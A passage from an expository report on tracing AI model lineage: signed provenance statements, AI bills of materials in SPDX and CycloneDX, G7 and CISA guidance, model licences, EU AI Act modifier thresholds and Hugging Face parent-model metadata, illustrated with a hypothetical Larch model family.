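Someone can disguise a copy by changing one weight slightly or by reordering the features inside a layer, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Either edit changes the tensor digest, so recognising such copies requires measures of similarity between weights, which a later section covers. A tensor digest also ignores the tokenizer and chat template, so it complements the file manifest but can't replace it.

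### Naming the parent in a signed statement

An OMS signature covers one release and normally contains nothing about its parent. The same in-toto format can also express lineage, with the child as the subject and the parent's digest in the predicate. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this a provenance claim: model X came from process P with inputs I, according to identity A. A simplified statement for the law firm's adapter might look like this:

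```
subject:      Larch-Law-LoRA    sha256: c81e40...
method:       LoRA training, rank 16
base model:   Larch-7B          sha256: 5ad09b...
signed by:    hale-moss
```

This would supply the exact reference to the base that adapter configurations lack. Before attaching the adapter, software could hash the installed base and refuse to continue if the digests differ. If the statement used a file-based digest, the software would also reject Larch-7B-mirror, even though the adapter would work with it, so a tensor digest would be needed for the software to accept that copy.

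For quantization, Sharif proposes a record containing digests of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization program, along with the method used. The record also lists each layer's rounding error, so that users can reject files with suspiciously large errors. This could catch someone who tampered with a few layers during quantization. It would help less against an attack that Sharif also describes, in which a model seems harmless at full precision but becomes malicious once quantized. If the attacker prepared the full-precision weights for this, honest quantization would activate the malicious behaviour with ordinary rounding errors.

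A merge needs one entry per parent. The statement for Larch-Blend-7B would contain the digests of Larch-Chat-7B and Larch-Code-7B, their shares of 50% each and the merging method. To trace the merge back to Larch-7B, a reader would then look for statements about the two parents. If the developer of Larch-Chat-7B never published one, the reader can't use statements to trace that side any further. Sharif's draft has no record for merges or adapters, and its record for full-precision weights refers to training data but has no field for a parent model.

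These statements are still only the signer's claims, but outsiders can test some of them. Anyone with Larch-7B and the same quantization program can repeat the conversion and see whether the digest matches, provided the program always gives the same output for the same input. A merge made by simple averaging is just as easy to repeat. Fine-tuning and adapter training are much harder to check, because repeating them requires the original training data and small differences between machines can change the result.

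SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for recording how software was built, offers a partial answer. The system that runs the job produces the record, so a developer can't write whatever they like in it. Google argued in 2023 that models need such records as well as signatures. Sigstore maintains a separate project for generating these records on GitHub's and Google's cloud services, but few users can expect to find such a record. Tan and colleagues assume that signed provenance will often be missing. They propose checking models before they enter a company's systems and quarantining those with too little evidence. They have not yet measured how well this works or how often it would quarantine harmless models.

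Sharif also wants to help customers who use a model through an API. The provider would sign each answer together with a digest of the weights that produced it. A dishonest provider could attach the wrong digest, so the scheme relies heavily on an additional field for evidence from the hardware about what it was running.

### Several statements about one model

Different parties may make many statements about a model during its life. Fernhill signs the release and adds a bill of materials, a hub confirms what it received, a customer's security team approves the files, and a quality team attaches test results. OMS developers have not decided how to name these statements or store them together.

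ralphbean, in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a discussion on the project's tracker, compares two layouts. In one, every statement has its own file, such as `model.slsa.sigstore.json`. In the other, which ralphbean prefers, all of them go into `model.sigstore.jsonl`, one per line, and each new statement becomes a new line at the end.

The choice affects what the model's own signature should cover. If it covered the shared file, adding a line to that file would break it. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean therefore argues that the signature should leave out all other statements. However, someone could then delete a statement, such as an unfavourable test result, without breaking the signature. ralphbean proposes that users list the statements they require and reject any model that lacks one. This works for favourable statements,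 but users wouldn't think to require an unfavourable one they had never heard of.

People also disagree about how much a signature should contain. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add details such as training data and model version to the OMS format. ralphbean wants to keep such information in separate statements, so that different people can sign different claims at different times. Separate statements have a practical advantage for recording lineage, because a researcher who works out a model's parent years later could publish a signed statement about it without the original publisher's help.

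Separate statements about a model must refer to it in the same way, but descriptions of the OMS statement's subject differ. In Sigstore's account of version 1.1.1, the subject is a list of files with their digests, while ralphbean describes it as a single root digest of the whole model. A root digest makes it easy to match statements from different sources by comparing digests. securesign's *Model Transparency*, a modified version of the signing software, has a command that prints one digest for a model folder.

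Container registries already identify each package by a single digest. In the OCI format, this is the digest of the package's manifest, which lists the package's parts by their own digests. ralphbean recommends storing signatures and other statements as separate packages that refer to the model, so that adding one doesn't change the model's digest. securesign's software can sign a package in a registry and later check whether a local folder matches it.

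ModelPack is a Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) project to standardise how people package models for these registries. The July 2025 version is based on the OCI image format, includes only part of a model's metadata, and treats the model's files as opaque binaries (CNCF, 2025). A ModelPack digest can therefore confirm that two packages are identical, but the same files may get a different package digest if someone divides them into parts differently.

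### Who signs models

NVIDIA has the longest record of routine signing. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025. Customers can download the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate to verify each model themselves.

The evidence that Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, uses OMS is weaker than the evidence for NGC, although the two are often mentioned together. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) refers in one place to the "integration" of OMS into Kaggle and in another to an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, Kaggle signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This is easy for publishers, but anyone who took over an account would also get valid signatures.

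IBM has signed models since Granite 4.0, released in early October 2025, and its *Granite 4 bets big on small models* states that all Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face are signed. IBM's user instructions, *Signature verification*, still call signing experimental and warn of possible breaking changes. Verification requires the complete repository with no file added, removed or modified, so it doesn't work for users who follow the common practice of downloading only the files they need.

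IBM's signatures are stored on Hugging Face as ordinary files. In late 2025 ralphbean noted that the hub had no feature for signing the models it receives, and that the OMS developers hoped to persuade the company to add one. Hugging Face does offer signed commits. According to its *Signing commits with GPG*, publishers can upload a public key to their account, and commits signed with the matching private key then get a "Verified" badge. The badge helps because Git lets people enter any name as a commit's author. But it applies to a commit on the hub, so someone who receives the weight files from elsewhere has no signature to check.

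For other large developers, users have to check each release for a signature file and look up the signer's expected identity on the developer's own website. Maruseac and colleagues thank contributors from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Intel, among others, but a company that helped design the format doesn't necessarily sign its own models with it. If a release has no signature, users can still compare digests with a copy from the developer's official account, but they are then relying on the hub to have kept that account and its files secure.

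## Bills of materials, and the licences and laws that ask for parentage

Publishers can record how models are related in a bill of materials, a kind of document software companies already use. A package URL has no place for a model's parents, and a signed manifest normally covers one release.

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, with the version, maker and licence of each, and records which components depend on others. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, a company can search these lists instead of examining every program it runs. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include a software bill of materials in the technical documentation of products with digital elements, according to *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner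 agencies.

### What an AI bill of materials adds

An AI bill of materials has to record where a model came from as well as what it contains. Scanning software can often find a library in a finished program, because a program that uses a library usually contains it or loads it. A fine-tuned model doesn't contain its parent in this way. Larch-Law-7B was fine-tuned from Larch-7B, but it is a single set of weights, and a scanner that lists its files would find nothing called Larch-7B.

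Training also involves more ingredients than ordinary programming. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) lists training data, training software, data for later refinement, weights and the software that runs the finished model. Different organisations often control different parts. A security hole in the program that runs Larch-7B belongs in the ordinary software inventory, while a backdoor in its weights or poisoned training data needs entries for models and datasets. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that an AI bill of materials must always include a full software bill of materials.

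### Identity and parents in SPDX and CycloneDX

Two bill-of-materials formats are widely used. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX comes from the security foundation OWASP. Both originally described software and later added support for models and datasets.

The stable version of SPDX is 3.0.1. SPDX (2024) defines its scope as software, AI models, datasets, licences, provenance and more, with a separate "profile", or set of fields, for AI. SPDX (2026) published the first release candidate for version 3.1 in January and warned that some features may still change. SPDX's *News & Announcements* listed no final release as of 12 October 2026. The candidate increases the types of relationship between entries from 59 to 76, according to Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026). FOSDEM's conference listing, *What is new in SPDX 3.1*, mentions new entries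 for AI agents, prompts and retrieval.

In SPDX a model is an `AIPackage`. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* explains that this is a special kind of software package, so it inherits the fields that any package has. The diagrams in OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0* show that these include version, download address and purl. SPDX records a model's parent as a relationship, which is a statement that connects two entries. SPDX's *RelationshipType* lists every relationship type in version 3.0.1, including `descendantOf`, `dependsOn` and `hasVariant`, but none of the listed types is specific to fine-tuning, quantization or merging.

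CycloneDX describes a model as a component of type `machine-learning-model`, with fields for name, version, purl and hashes, and a model card for details such as architecture and training data. The model's parents can go in the list of ancestors in `pedigree`, a general field that CycloneDX created for modified software. CISA cites the December 2025 edition of the standard, ECMA-424, which corresponds to CycloneDX 1.7.

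Either format can express the relationships in the Larch family, though some details have no dedicated field:

| | SPDX 3.0.1 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of a model | Name, version, purl and hash | Name, version, purl and hash |
| Parent of a fine-tune | `descendantOf` | Entry in the list of ancestors |
| Adapter | `dependsOn` and `descendantOf` the base | Dependency on the base, which is also an ancestor |
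| 4-bit quantization | `descendantOf` the original; number of bits as free text or a key and value | The original as ancestor; number of bits as a free-form property |
| Merge with 50% shares | `descendantOf` both parents; shares as keys and values | Both parents as ancestors; shares as free-form properties or notes |

The keys and values in the SPDX column would go in SPDX's *hyperparameter* field, which is meant for training settings such as learning rate and batch size. An author could add `share_of_Larch-Chat-7B = 0.5` there, but another author might call the same quantity `merge_weight_1`, and software reading both records would not match the two. The training method goes in a free-text field, *informationAboutTraining*, and SPDX mentions fine-tuning as one technique to describe there.

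SPDX can describe a merge more exactly, because it can record a process as well as its result. An author could create a `Build` entry with Larch-Chat-7B and Larch-Code-7B as inputs, Larch-Blend-7B as output and the merging program as a tool. The same pattern works for quantization, and would give a reader most of what they need to repeat the conversion if the author also recorded the settings.

Publishers can choose whether to fill in any of this. SPDX's *AI* sets two conditions for a record to conform to the AI profile. Each model must have exactly one declared licence, which is the one found in the package, and one concluded licence, which is the one the record's author believes applies. A model with no recorded parent can meet both conditions, but an author can hardly work out the concluded licence without knowing the parent. If the law firm put a permissive licence on Larch-Law-7B, Fernhill's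 stricter terms for Larch-7B might still apply, in which case the declared and concluded licences should differ.

### A record for the law firm's adapter

In simplified SPDX, and with shortened commits and digests, a record for Larch-Law-LoRA could look like this:

```
AIPackage: Larch-Law-LoRA
  packageUrl:      pkg:huggingface/hale-moss/Larch-Law-LoRA@41f7c2...
  Hash:            sha256 c81e40...
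  hyperparameter:  lora_rank = 16

AIPackage: Larch-7B
  packageUrl:      pkg:huggingface/Fernhill/Larch-7B@7c1e0b...
  Hash:            sha256 5ad09b...

Larch-Law-LoRA  dependsOn     Larch-7B
Larch-Law-LoRA  descendantOf  Larch-7B
```

A complete record would also include the licence entries. Larch-7B consists of several files, so its hash here is the root digest of Fernhill's manifest.

Someone installing the adapter needs `dependsOn`, because the adapter doesn't run without its base, while someone tracing a flaw in Larch-7B needs `descendantOf`. For Larch-Law-7B, which has the adapter merged into the base weights, the firm would keep `descendantOf` and drop `dependsOn`, since that model runs on its own.

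### What the G7 and CISA ask for

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. The seven countries' cybersecurity agencies issued it jointly, in collaboration with the European Commission. The agencies describe the elements as "not mandatory" and say they create no requirements, standards or legislation, although some countries may require parts of the same information under other laws. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the list to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

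The list has 50 elements in seven groups, and 13 of them describe models. To identify a model, the agencies ask for a name, a version, a producer, a digest and the algorithm that produced it. They also ask for at least one machine-readable identifier, such as a purl or an entry in CPE, an older naming scheme that vulnerability databases use. If a model has several identifiers, the record should include all of them.

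The request for a digest doesn't specify exactly what to hash. The G7's example is "the hash of the weights or model file or other model related artifacts". One author might hash the first of Larch-7B's three weight files, and another might use the root digest of the manifest. Both would have followed the guidance, but a program comparing their records would find no match.

The G7 puts lineage in the model's description, next to its capabilities and known limitations, rather than in a separate element. The examples given are a predecessor used for fine-tuning or distillation and any known derivatives. The G7 doesn't ask for the parent's purl or digest there, so an author could fill in the element with "based on a Larch model". Friedman and Leiserson's own starter list is better suited to tracing because it has a separate entry for lineage. It also distinguishes the supplier, who provided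 the model to the user, from the origin, who first created, trained or published it. For Larch-7B-mirror, the supplier would be whoever re-uploaded it and the origin would be Fernhill.

CISA's July 2026 guidance covers all software, including AI, and creates no new requirements either. It adds no AI-specific elements and refers readers to the G7 list for those. Several agencies worked on both documents, but the two differ in ways that matter for derived models.

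The G7 uses "dependency relationship" both for a component that another includes and for one from which another "is largely derived". CISA limits it to a component that another needs to operate. Under CISA's definition, Larch-Law-LoRA depends on Larch-7B, but Larch-Law-7B doesn't. Merging the adapter into the base would therefore remove Larch-7B from the minimum record, even though the merged weights still derive from Fernhill's. CISA suggests that authors treat code copied from another project as a dependency. An author could extend this to weights, but the guidance doesn't discuss that case.

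The agencies also disagree about who counts as the producer. The G7 allows several names and suggests naming companies involved in pre-training, later training or fine-tuning, while CISA asks for exactly one. A record that follows the G7 could list both Fernhill and the law firm as producers of Larch-Law-7B, which would give readers at least a hint of its parentage. A record that follows CISA could list only one of them.

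CISA is the stricter of the two about missing information. It says authors should state whether they don't know a fact or are withholding it. This would improve lineage records, where an empty field could mean that the model has no parent, that nobody knows the parent, or that the publisher chose not to name it.

### Passing integrity claims down a chain

Safronov and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the company NquiringMinds, designed the Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM) to give others a verifiable record of how a model was made. In its dependency model, a collection of training datasets and a piece of training code make up a trained system, which produces weights. The weights belong to a configuration, which combines with the software that runs the model to form the inference system that people use.

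Each of these objects has a version, a digest and a signature, and each one links back to the objects that went into it. For Larch-7B the chain could work like this:

1. The data team hashes each training dataset and signs the result.
2. Fernhill signs a description of the training code, including its own software bill of materials.
3. After training, Fernhill signs the digest of the weights together with references to the signed data and code.
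4. A company that deploys Larch-7B signs a description of its system, which refers to the signed weights.

Someone examining the deployed system can follow the references back to the datasets, checking a signature and a digest at each step. If anyone has since replaced a dataset or changed a weight, the digests no longer match. When researchers report a vulnerability in a training library, a company can follow the same links forward to find which models it trained with that library and which products use them.

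A valid TAIBOM signature, like any other, doesn't show that the signed data or weights are harmless, and Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" in TAIBOM doesn't mean secure. When they compare TAIBOM with other formats, they rate its intended features but don't measure how well those features work in practice.

SPDX 3.0.1 has `Build` entries with inputs and outputs, so Safronov and colleagues are somewhat unfair when they write that SPDX has no construct to relate code to the resulting models. Their stronger point is that neither SPDX nor CycloneDX requires anyone to connect these entries through signed digests.

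The TAIBOM objects that Safronov and colleagues describe lead from data to weights, but none represents a parent model, which leaves a gap in tracing derived models. Because TAIBOM treats weights as a kind of data, the law firm could perhaps list Larch-7B's weights among its inputs. The firm would still need a convention to show that these weights were the starting point for training and the other inputs were training examples.

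### Records that come from tests

In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), Nathanson, Lee and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory began with a conventional bill of materials, a form with ten categories ranging from training data to ethical considerations. They tested it on the laboratory's internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models, and were dissatisfied with it. Many questions required information that the publisher had not released or that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to be practical for many models.

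Their replacement, the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, uses automated checks wherever possible. It has 41 fields in five categories, and each field has a level of obligation. A digest for every file is compulsory, but recording the base model, the quantization method and any adapters is only recommended.

Nathanson and colleagues tested the framework on a 4-bit version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Their software accepted only file formats that can't run hidden code when loaded, and it compared each weight file's SHA-256 digest with a recorded one. It accepted an intact file but blocked a file in an unsafe format and a copy of the weights in which the team had changed one byte.

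These results show that the loading checks work against two simple attacks. They don't show where the weights came from, and Nathanson and colleagues describe no comparison with the full-precision original. In an AIRS record, too, the publisher declares the base model.

The framework also includes tests of behaviour, which were much less conclusive. A test for signs that a model had seen particular texts in training scored 0.646 on 30 items, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team recommends such tests only for deciding what to examine more closely.

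To see how much of an AIRS record would fit into existing formats, Nathanson and colleagues compared its fields with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 in October 2025. Their verdicts on identity and parentage were:

| AIRS field | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Name, identifier, version, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Digest of every file | No | Yes |
| Signature for the release | No | No |
| Base model | Yes | No |
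| Quantization method | No | No |
| Adapters | No | No |

Two of these verdicts look too harsh. The ISO/IEC draft of SPDX 3 has a class called `Hash`, and Safronov and colleagues also found that SPDX allows checksums on files. CycloneDX has a list of ancestors, and Friedman and Leiserson say both formats support lineage. Nathanson and colleagues were looking for fields that matched their own, which may be why they passed over general-purpose ones.

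The verdicts on quantization and adapters are more accurate. An author can record quantizations and adapters in either format, as the table for the Larch family shows, but only with general relationships and improvised labels. To list every 4-bit descendant of Larch-7B, a security team would have to search free text.

### Why suppliers do or don't produce these records

Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the relevant fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers mark the gaps, hoping this will make secrecy less normal.

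SPDX and CycloneDX define how to record many facts, and the G7 has listed desirable ones, but customers and suppliers have not agreed on a minimum, so even a willing supplier has to guess what a record should contain. Friedman and Leiserson expect some companies to invest too little as a result and others to collect data that nobody uses. A supplier with many customers may have to prepare a different record for each. Friedman and Leiserson also single out the lineage of merged or extensively retrained models as hard to state precisely.

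Even so, a supplier with well-organised records can quickly tell a customer whether its product contains a particular model, and can find out sooner whether a new vulnerability affects it. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that reports keeping AI bills of materials internally, possibly because it expects governments to require them. They offer no survey of suppliers, so it is unclear how common this is. Friedman led the US government's work on software bills of materials and writes as an advocate of the idea.

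They propose working on supply and demand together. Industry, researchers and governments would agree on a minimum record, while contracts would start by requiring suppliers to keep an internal inventory of their software, models and datasets. The payment card industry already has a comparable rule for software. Their draft legislation would give officials 540 days to define the minimum record and another 180 to write it into procurement rules, so contracts might not have to include an AI bill of materials until about two years after such a law passed.

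The internal inventory would come sooner but would help customers less, because they would not see it and would have to trust the supplier's statement that it exists and is good enough.

### Claims and liability

The main weakness of a bill of materials is that it records what its author claims. A company could build a model from Larch-7B, name a different model as the parent and still publish a valid record. Signing the record wouldn't make it true, and CISA's minimum elements don't include checks of accuracy or completeness.

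Friedman and Leiserson answer that a written claim has legal consequences. If a customer's contract includes a bill of materials and the product differs from it, the difference can be a breach of contract "on its face", and the customer wouldn't have to show that anyone intended to deceive them. Laws against false claims can add penalties. A signature strengthens the case because the supplier can't easily deny having made the statement.

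This works well between a company and a paying customer. Most people who download a model from a hub have no such contract, and an anonymous uploader has little to fear from a lawsuit. Liability also depends on someone discovering the difference.

Repeating a quantization or a simple merge can expose some false claims. For a fine-tune, an investigator can compare the weights with those of the declared parent and other candidates, using methods described in a later section. Both checks are easier when the record includes the parent's purl and digest, which identify the exact model to compare, whereas "based on a Larch model" would leave dozens of candidates.

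An omitted parent is harder to deal with than a false one because the record contains no false statement about parentage. CISA's rule on missing information would partly solve this problem. If a supplier had fine-tuned a model from Larch-7B, writing "unknown" for the parent would be a false statement, and writing "withheld" would be an admission that it was holding information back.

### Licences that require a parent's name

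Some model licences require developers to disclose a model's parentage. Under Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License, from July 2024, anyone who distributes the model or a derivative of it must include a copy of the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama", for example on a website or in the product's documentation. If they use Llama to create or improve another AI model and make that model available, its name must begin with "Llama".

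The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs. If Fernhill had adopted the same wording for Larch-7B, the start-up behind Larch-Mini-1B would have to keep "Larch" at the front of the name, even though its model has none of Fernhill's weights.

Such a name is a useful but imprecise clue to a model's parentage. "Llama" doesn't identify the parent's version or size, or whether the developer used its weights or only its outputs. A merge of a Llama model with one from another family would carry the Llama name and might not mention the other parent. Anyone can also put "Llama" at the start of the name of a model unrelated to Meta's.

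Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, took a different approach with Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. Its licence is the permissive MIT licence with one added condition. A company must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in the user interface of any commercial product or service that uses the model or a derivative and that has either

- more than 100 million monthly active users, or
- more than 20 million US dollars in monthly revenue.

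Crossing either threshold is enough to require displaying the name. A coding assistant with 200,000 subscribers who each pay $120 a month would take in $24 million a month, so it would have to display the name even though it has far fewer than 100 million users. If each subscriber paid $90 instead, it would take in $18 million and would not have to display the name.

Below the thresholds, the only duty is the MIT licence's ordinary one to keep the copyright and licence notice in copies of the model. A company that runs a fine-tuned version on its own servers and sells access to it gives nobody a copy, so its users may never see that notice. The added condition applies to products, including large services of this kind. Outsiders may still struggle to tell whether it applies, since private companies seldom publish monthly revenue. The condition drew wide attention in the dispute over Cursor's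 coding model Composer 2, which a later section covers.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) to, among other things, keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of the training content. Friedman and Leiserson note that the Act doesn't specifically require an AI bill of materials. But someone who modifies another company's model has to know whether they now count as a provider under the Act too.

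In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. This happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge directly, the Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training, as an indicator. A modifier counts as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The modifier's duties are then limited to the modification, so they would add a description of their changes and new training data to the existing documentation.

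A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight for every token of training text. Suppose Fernhill trained Larch-7B on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 7 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens = 6.3 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²³ operations. If the law firm fine-tuned all of the weights on 100 million tokens of legal text, it would use 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one 50,000th of the threshold. Training an adapter on the same text would take somewhat fewer, and quantizing the model would take far fewer. To become a provider, the firm would have to continue training on more than five trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore stays far below the threshold, however much it changes the model's behaviour.

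The calculation requires the amount of compute used to train the original model, which its developer may not have published. For modifiers who can't find or estimate it, the Commission sets a fixed threshold. If the Act classes the original model as posing systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

Suppose a publisher of legal databases continues training Larch-7B on one trillion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10²² operations. If Fernhill has disclosed how much text it used, the run is a fifth of the threshold and the publisher isn't a provider. If Fernhill hasn't disclosed the figure and the publisher can't estimate it, the run exceeds the fixed threshold by about a quarter, and the publisher takes on a provider's duties.

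## What model hubs record, and what publishers leave out

AI bills of materials are not yet widely used. On a model hub, the main record of a model's parent is usually one optional field that the publisher fills in.

### The base_model field and the model tree

A repository on Hugging Face can have a model card, a README file that describes the model. The card starts with a block of metadata in YAML, a simple format of names and values. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the publisher names the model's parent there in a field called `base_model`. The law firm's card for its adapter could begin:

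```
license: other
base_model: Fernhill/Larch-7B
base_model_relation: adapter
```

A model's relation to its parent can be `finetune`, `adapter`, `quantized` or `merge`. If the publisher leaves the relation out, the hub infers it. For a merge, the publisher lists two or more parents, but the list has no field for how much each one contributed.

The hub uses these entries to build the "model tree" on each model's page. A user can go from the adapter's page to Larch-7B, and from there to every model whose card names Larch-7B as its parent, without Fernhill having to do anything. Each card usually covers only one step of descent, so a single blank field can cut off a whole branch. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes the tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 derived models over five generations. Only two of Granite's 18 immediate children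 had descendants. If the developer of either had left the field blank, everything below that model would have been missing from Granite's tree.

None of the four relation types covers distillation, so the start-up behind Larch-Mini-1B would have to omit the model's teacher or declare the wrong relation. Listing two parents can also mislead. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, cite NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B, which has a "merge" link to both an image model from Google and a Qwen language model. Networks this different can't be merged by averaging their weights, so Eagle presumably uses them as separate parts. The hub may have inferred a merge because the card listed more than one parent.

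The field that names a model's parent contains a repository name, with no commit or digest, so the reference breaks if the parent's owner deletes the repository. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,612 of the 33,870 parent models it identified on Hugging Face no longer existed. One deleted version of the image generator Stable Diffusion left 3,038 broken references.

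Owners can edit the metadata in a form, in the README or with a Python library, and many training programs add it automatically. Other people can propose a change, which the owner may accept or ignore. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* states that publishing a model doesn't require a card. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that `base_model` is also unverified, so a publisher can name any parent.

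OpenCSG, another model hub, has a similar design. Its *Model Cards* recommends that publishers include a README with YAML metadata. Its *Model Tree* shows fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations under a base model.

### How many models name a parent

Hugging Face had about 2.9 million public model repositories in July 2026. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected 2,942,466 records for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. Publishers created 100,576 of these repositories in 2022 and 1,145,805 in 2025.

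Wei and colleagues made the largest count of declared parents. They downloaded the metadata of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and looked for each model's parent in the tags that the hub makes from `base_model`. If they found none, they searched the adapter configuration and the rest of the card's metadata. They found a parent for 750,495 models, or 29%.

Removing faulty and unclear links left a network of 685,139 models, including 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges. One connected group contained 44% of the network, and the rest was split among more than 29,000 small groups. Some of these groups may actually belong together, because the method misses undeclared links. It also accepts false declarations.

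Some of the other 71% of models have no parent to record because their developers trained them from scratch. None of these censuses separates those models from derived models with a blank parent field, so the share of derived models whose publishers hide or omit the parent is unknown.

People often quote a different figure, that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Bin Adil and Aamir attribute it to Horwitz and colleagues, who proposed a "Model Atlas", a map of all public models and their lines of descent. But Horwitz and colleagues use the number inconsistently, writing in one passage that over 60% of models have no documentation at all and in another that over 60% of the atlas is unknown, mainly because uploaders don't name a parent. They also write that fewer than 30% of models specify a parent, which would leave more than 70% without one.

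The number seems to come from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group. The researchers examined over 800,000 models and used a language model to read the model cards. At least 36% of the models had no card, and about 60% either had no card or had one with no useful information about the model's origin.

Cards in the remaining 40% often named the root of the family instead of the immediate parent. The researchers checked 500 cards by hand and estimated that fewer than half of this group, or at most a fifth of all models, named the actual parent.

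Wei and colleagues' 29% is the best available figure for the share of models with a declared parent. Horwitz and colleagues found a similar share about a year earlier, when the hub had about a million fewer models.

Repository counts are also a poor guide to what people download. Quantized models make up 18% of Wei and colleagues' network but accounted for 4% of downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads in that study, and models with continued pretraining for 16%. Four trained annotators collected details for the study by hand when the metadata and model cards didn't supply them.

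### Licences and other missing details

Erfan and colleagues studied the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the hub. They ran an OWASP program that turns a model's page into a bill of materials, and checked which fields it had filled. Every record had a name, a version and a package URL (purl). A licence appeared in 73% and a training dataset in 39%. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

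Several fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 records. The program probably could not extract them, since it is unlikely that no publisher had written about intended use or training. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's limits may have affected the results. They report no field for a parent model, although they had collected that information from the hub.

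The 73% figure for licences is probably too high for the hub as a whole, because popular models tend to be better documented. Horwitz and colleagues put the share of all models with licence details at only 8%. Differences between the two teams' samples may explain part of the gap.

Model repositories often have a licence label but not the licence text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with common permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which require copies to include the licence text and copyright notice. Only 4.2% of the repositories contained the full text, and 3.2% had both the text and a notice. Jewitt and colleagues argue that reusing a model without the text and notice may fall outside the licence.

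Their sample came from the better-documented part of the hub. Each model had at least one "like" or was an ancestor of a model that did. Each also had a declared training dataset, either its own or an ancestor's, and was used by at least one application on GitHub. Models without these features are unlikely to have more complete licence files.

Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels of 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models and found that 15% of the pairs had different labels. The changes were mostly towards looser terms. Google's Gemma licence, which restricts some uses, most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. The comparison covers only labels, so it can't show which publishers had permission for the change.

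Even simple facts about a file, such as whether it is quantized, can be hard to get from the metadata. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, searched model names and tags for terms such as `gguf` and `4bit` because the hub had no single field for quantization. Horwitz and colleagues found that some models had the wrong quantization label and others had none, and they recommend checking the data type of the tensors instead.

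### Parents named in the text but not in the metadata

A publisher can name the parent model in the card's text but leave the `base_model` field blank. People who read the whole card will learn which model is the parent, but the derived model won't appear in the parent's model tree or in searches filtered by base model.

*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examines HuggingBench, a test in which software has to identify the parent of a derived model. The test's creators had removed the metadata from the model cards but left the text. A simple program that listed the model names in each card's text found the right parent in 54.3% of 2,055 cases, almost always as the first name listed. All of these models had a known parent, so the share may be lower for models whose parent field is blank.

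Software writes some of the text in model cards. Laufer and colleagues found a phrase such as "automatically generated" in the cards of about 30% of derived models. On average, a derived model's card was about half as long as its parent's.

In a public discussion of Nex-N2-mini, a model from nex-agi, people disagreed about whether the publisher had adequately disclosed the base model. One user called the model card deceptive because the model was a fine-tune of Qwen 3.5 and the model tree didn't show it. The user complained that the only mention was "buried 2/3 of the way down the page". The publisher replied that it had never meant to hide anything and posted benchmark results for the new model next to Qwen's. Another user pointed out that the Qwen base was mentioned in the benchmark text, which would be a bad place to hide it because most readers go straight there.

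Both users had a point. The publisher had disclosed the parent elsewhere in the card, so the missing line of metadata is weak evidence that it meant to conceal the parent. But without that line, a company that searched the model tree for descendants of Qwen 3.5 would have missed Nex-N2-mini.

### How people trace lineage, and what stops them

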